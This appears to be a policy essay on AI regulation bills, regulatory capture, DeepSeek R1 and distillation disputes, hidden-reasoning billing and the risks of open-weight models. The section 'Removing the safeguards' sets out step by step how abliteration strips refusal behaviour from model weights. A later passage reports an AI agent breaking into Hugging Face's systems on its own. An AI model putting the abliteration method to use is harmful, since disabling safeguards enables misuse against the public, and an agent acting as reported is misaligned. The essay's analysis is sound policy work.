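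The large firms' opposition is strong evidence that they did not design SB 1047 for their own benefit, but weaker evidence about the bill's effects. A rule can cost every firm money but cost the leaders' rivals more, so a leader might oppose a rule that would protect it from competition. A firm might also oppose a state law while hoping for a federal one it prefers, as OpenAI may have done after asking for licences in 2023.

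The bill could also have led to the same result in two ways that don't depend on lobbying. The first is by reducing the supply of open-weight models. Small companies often build on models that large ones release. The bill would have kept the original developer responsible for most modified versions of a large model, even though it can't take back weights it has released, which gave developers a reason to keep large models closed. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, made this point in a comment on the veto letter. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, an Understanding AI article written after a week of conversations with both sides, reached a similar conclusion. It credits Wiener with narrowing the bill in important ways and says that some critics were attacking provisions he had already removed, but it agrees with them that the bill could have discouraged large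 open-weight releases. This argument is better than the one about compliance costs, because a start-up below the bill's thresholds could be exempt from every duty and still lose the supply of models it builds on. This would not be regulatory capture, though, since Meta, the most prominent American company releasing such models, opposed the bill.

The other route is the legal standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in his comment on the letter that developers would have to guess what a court would later consider reasonable. He argued that the safest course would be to copy everyone else, so safety practice would freeze. If he is right, the largest laboratories would set the standard because everyone would copy them. But copying is not a complete defence in American negligence law. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, a court held tugboat owners liable for going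 to sea without working radios, even though few tugs carried them. A developer that copied its rivals' inadequate tests could also be found liable.

Capture can also produce less regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. The 17 AI policy experts they interviewed worried mainly about missing or weak rules, and about rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, also describe governments as complicit. On this account, the lobbying against SB 1047 is more likely to be an example of capture than the bill itself. That does not show the veto was a mistake, since companies can also lobby against bad bills.

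SB 53 raises a subtler version of the problem. Anthropic endorsed it, and the leading laboratories were already publishing safety frameworks, so requiring one added little to their burden. The revenue threshold spares small competitors, so the law creates little barrier to entry. But it may also change very little, because it requires companies to describe what they already do.

### Who stood to gain

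In July 2024, critics of SB 1047 accused Dan Hendrycks of backing a law that would create customers for his own business. Hendrycks headed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. Jan Alberts repeated the charge in a comment on the veto letter, writing that the bill's supporters "stand to gain monetarily" and had set up companies to benefit from it.

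The company denied the charge, and Hendrycks gave up his stake. The critics had found a real conflict of interest, because a law requiring annual outside audits creates demand for safety testing, whether or not Gray Swan meant to carry out the audits. But they had much less evidence that money was his motive. Hendrycks's organisation had published its statement on extinction risk in May 2023, more than a year before Gray Swan's public launch, and Understanding AI reports that he put the chance of an existential risk from powerful AI at 80%. Someone who believes that has enough reason to want the bill without a financial stake. Selling the shares removed his financial interest but did not settle whether the audits were a good idea.

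The same test applies to the bill's opponents. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI start-ups, campaigned against SB 1047, and two of its partners and the chief technology officer of its cryptocurrency arm signed the veto letter. Their financial interest was larger than Hendrycks's, and they did not divest. Aaronson, who supported the bill, had recently finished working at OpenAI, which opposed it, and wrote that he had never been offered equity there.

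Rao discloses a tie of his own on his Office Hours profile, which lists technical due diligence for investors including Andreessen Horowitz. Checking whether a start-up's technology works as its founders say is ordinary consulting work, and it gives no grounds for inferring that the firm influenced his opinions. There is also no statement from him on SB 1047.

His remarks on AI politics that have known dates concern other disputes. In August 2025 he commented on a pro-AI super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In February 2026 he objected to the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models, although he dislikes most of the company's policies. This objection does not show that he opposes regulation in general, because a threat against one supplier differs from a law that applies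 to every developer.

### The MONITOR Act

Licensing has since returned to Congress. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It adds that the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

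Two rival proposals would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

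The capture argument is stronger against the MONITOR Act than it was against SB 1047. SB 1047 would have let a developer release a model and defend the decision later, but a small company that had to wait a few extra months for a licence could lose its funding. How much the act would favour large laboratories depends on which models need approval and how quickly the regulator decides. The act also relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing, so their owners would have a commercial interest in strict rules, much like the one critics saw in Gray Swan. The SAFE AI Act avoids that conflict by having the government test models itself. None of the three bills is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

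## Open models and closed laboratories

Rao has said more about open models than about regulation, though only in short posts. Several posts from July 2024 to July 2025 discuss what closed laboratories, especially OpenAI, ask outsiders to take on trust. They relate to who can check a laboratory's claims, how much customers can see of what they pay for, and how much competition the laboratory faces.

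### Who deserves credit for R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that R1 performed on par with o1 at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

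DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it trained R1. The main technique was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The model writes a batch of answers to one problem, the program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above the batch's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the 4 right answers and discourages the other 12. In DeepSeek's first experiment, the model received no worked examples of reasoning, but its reasoning grew longer and it began to revisit its mistakes.

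OpenAI had not published o1's methods. In late January its chief research officer, Mark Chen, congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1. That month, Rao wrote that credit for the techniques in R1 should go to R1's authors unless OpenAI opened its code history. This dated record of changes to its software could show whether OpenAI had the techniques first. Rao's rule resembles the usual practice in science of crediting whoever publishes first. That is a fair way to give credit, but it doesn't establish who had the idea first. OpenAI may well have had it first, since o1 came out before R1.

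OpenAI had a different complaint, about distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Companies commonly do this with their own models, and DeepSeek used R1 to produce training examples for smaller models. But OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, and in Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025), the company said it had seen some evidence that groups in China were doing so.

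Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly seen large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts that they linked to DeepSeek. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* notes that OpenAI gave no proof. *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* reports that OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, adding that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs for distillation.

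Even if the charge of distillation is true, OpenAI does not deserve the credit for R1's techniques. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from customers, so customers could not simply collect it and train on it, and DeepSeek would still have had to work out the reinforcement learning. Distillation would matter more to DeepSeek's reputation for thrift, because OpenAI would have paid for part of the work.

### What published weights can verify

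R1's weights cannot settle either dispute. Anyone can run the model, repeat its test scores and measure its running costs, but the weights don't contain a list of the texts DeepSeek trained it on or a record of who invented what. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, called DeepSeek's models "at best 'open weights'" because the company had withheld the training data and crucial elements of the training process. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, DeepSeek did give R1 the permissive MIT licence and later published some of its software. The software included libraries for matrix arithmetic and file storage, which help engineers but don't show how DeepSeek developed R1.

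DeepSeek has not released its own code history either, so Rao was asking OpenAI for more than DeepSeek had provided. The R1 paper supported DeepSeek's claim to credit more than the weights did, because it let other researchers try the method. Within days, a group at Berkeley reported reproducing the effect in a small model playing a number game, for about $30.

A few developers come much closer to the openness that verification needs. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code, and lists the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo as one of his open-source examples. Most of the best-known releases fall short of this. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

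### Paying for hidden reasoning

Developers who use a model through a company's servers usually pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. For the first version of o1, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens and counted the model's reasoning as output. It showed developers the number of reasoning tokens but not the reasoning itself. If o1 wrote 4,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the developer paid 30 cents for the output, including 27 cents for the hidden reasoning.

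In September 2024, Rao predicted a rule against charging for reasoning tokens that users cannot see. Instead, the practice has spread, and by mid-2025 Google and Anthropic were also charging for all of a model's reasoning while showing users a summary.

Rao had identified a real problem. A customer who can't see the reasoning can't tell whether the model needed 4,500 tokens or repeated itself, and has to trust the company's count. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the text, including competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the model's unpolished reasoning for signs of manipulation. The competitive reason has since become more persuasive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to extract reasoning from its Claude models. The company's response included stopping users from editing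 conversation history.

A rule that made companies publish all of their models' reasoning would give rivals training material, but a rule about how companies charge for reasoning could avoid this. A company could keep the reasoning private and set a fixed price per answer, although it would then save money by having the model generate less reasoning. It could also let an independent auditor check its token counts.

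Seeing the tokens would help customers check the bill more than it would help them check the answer. As Rao recognised in a 2023 paper with Lyu and others, a model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. Open weights solve the billing problem because customers can run the model themselves and count every token, or choose among competing hosts. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are open models catching up* (2026) that one of these hosts, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, about twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

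### Openness and competition

In July 2024, OpenAI was using a five-level scale of progress towards general intelligence: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The company placed itself on the first level, close to the second. Rao dismissed the levels. OpenAI was assessing its own progress, and it had published no test for moving from one level to the next. Still, the scale has been a good rough forecast. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model two months later, coding agents followed, and the 2026 disproof of Erdős's conjecture is arguably the work of an innovator.

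Rao welcomed Google's Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics chip, when it came out in March 2025. The same month, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and urged the US government to restrict Chinese models, and Rao posted a reaction. OpenAI stood to gain from a restriction because Chinese companies were giving away a rival product. Its security argument was stronger for DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, than for downloaded weights, which can run without an internet connection. But a developer could train harmful behaviour into a model in ways that are hard to find by inspecting the weights.

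Others have argued at greater length that open models promote competition. According to Understanding AI, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in July 2024 that open-weight models let more small players bring ideas to market. The same week, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

A company can also release a model to weaken competition. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the court case Musk v. Altman, Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before OpenAI's rival Stability did. He thought such a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

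In the spring of 2025, OpenAI announced an open language model. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called it the company's first since GPT-2 and cited demand from developers who wanted to customise a model or keep full control of their data (Willison, 2025). OpenAI then postponed the release, and Altman said in July that the company needed more time for safety tests because nobody can take weights back once they are out. Rao commented on the delay that month, and OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August. Given the 2022 email, it's reasonable to wonder about commercial motives, but Altman's stated reason for the delay is also the main argument against open models.

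It is also unclear who will pay for open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that training a model costs far more in hardware and energy than traditional open-source software does. He adds that if the distillation accusations are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Closed laboratories would then have less reason to spend, which would leave open ones with less to copy. He also suspects that Chinese state subsidies play a part, but admits that outsiders can only guess how large.

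### Removing the safeguards

A closed laboratory can suspend a user who asks for help with an attack, and can fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once. It loses both powers over a model it has released as weights. Users can also remove the safeguards themselves, most simply by a method known as abliteration:

1. Run the model on many requests that it refuses and many that it answers, and record its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each request.
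2. Subtract the average for the answered requests from the average for the refused ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to refusing.
3. Edit the weights so that the model can no longer write anything along that direction. In symbols, each relevant weight matrix W becomes W − rrᵀW, where r is the direction scaled to length one.

The edited model keeps most of its abilities but rarely refuses requests. Such editing used to take time and expertise, but has recently become far easier and more popular, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

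Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed in July 2026. The number measures supply better than harm, because one popular model can have dozens of edited copies and many users want them for legal purposes. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions accounts on X that use such models to make pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a Trump Tower. Such evidence is anecdotal because developers cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) more systematically traces uncensored models through their links to other models and datasets, and cites earlier research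 showing that criminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models.

Hacking is a more immediate worry. Hugging Face has removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that plenty of others remained. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models", which gives anyone frontier capability with no guardrails. He has an interest in the warning because his company sells protection against such attacks. He was also describing what the models make possible, not counting attacks. Cybersecurity officials had already spent a year warning that AI agents would soon attack at a speed and scale that could overwhelm conventional defences, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). But their warning was about AI agents in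 general, which closed models can also power.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of open models say that people protecting computer systems need them as much as attackers do. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without a human directing it. The models that broke in were American, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO*. According to Fortune, the company turned to a Chinese open model after the guardrails on American ones hindered its defence. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that open source is the fastest way to give everyone the capabilities defenders need.

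Delangue's company depends on open models. Closed laboratories could meet part of his complaint by giving vetted defenders less restricted versions of their models, though that would help a large security team more than a small, unvetted firm. His argument is also stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because a defender can use a model to find and fix a software flaw in hours, but no one can distribute a vaccine that fast.

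### How far behind open models are

Much of the risk and most of the competitive value of open models depend on how close they are to the best closed ones. R1 came four months after o1, and the gap has stayed about the same. In its September 2026 comparison, Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. On a separate index of general ability, the best open model scored three points below the best closed one and cost 60% as much. The top four models were all closed and the next four were all open.

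In the autumn, Hugging Face estimated that open models were two to five months behind closed ones, at a tenth of the cost, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the site in August, as Stan reports, so the restrictions OpenAI wanted would now remove a large part of the supply.

Open models have also become more useful. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that its successors GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Rao's concern for competition is therefore better supported now than it was in early 2025.

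Forecasts of the gap differ. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, and if the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) instead predicts that American closed laboratories will draw clearly ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since Mozilla's comparison.

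A lag of about four months gives defenders some time to prepare with a closed model before anyone can download an equally capable one. But keeping one laboratory's weights closed only delays misuse unless every other capable developer does the same. In mid-2026, most of the largest technology companies backed an open letter against banning open-weight models. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argues that this requirement would effectively be a ban.

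Whether Iaso is right depends on how the test treats safeguards. A realistic test of an open model has to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. A closed model with the same dangerous abilities could pass because its safeguards stay in place, while the open one would fail. Below that level of ability, both would pass. The rule would then ban only the most capable open models, which also put the most competitive pressure on closed laboratories. Zhou reports that the US government had not banned Chinese open models by October and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases.
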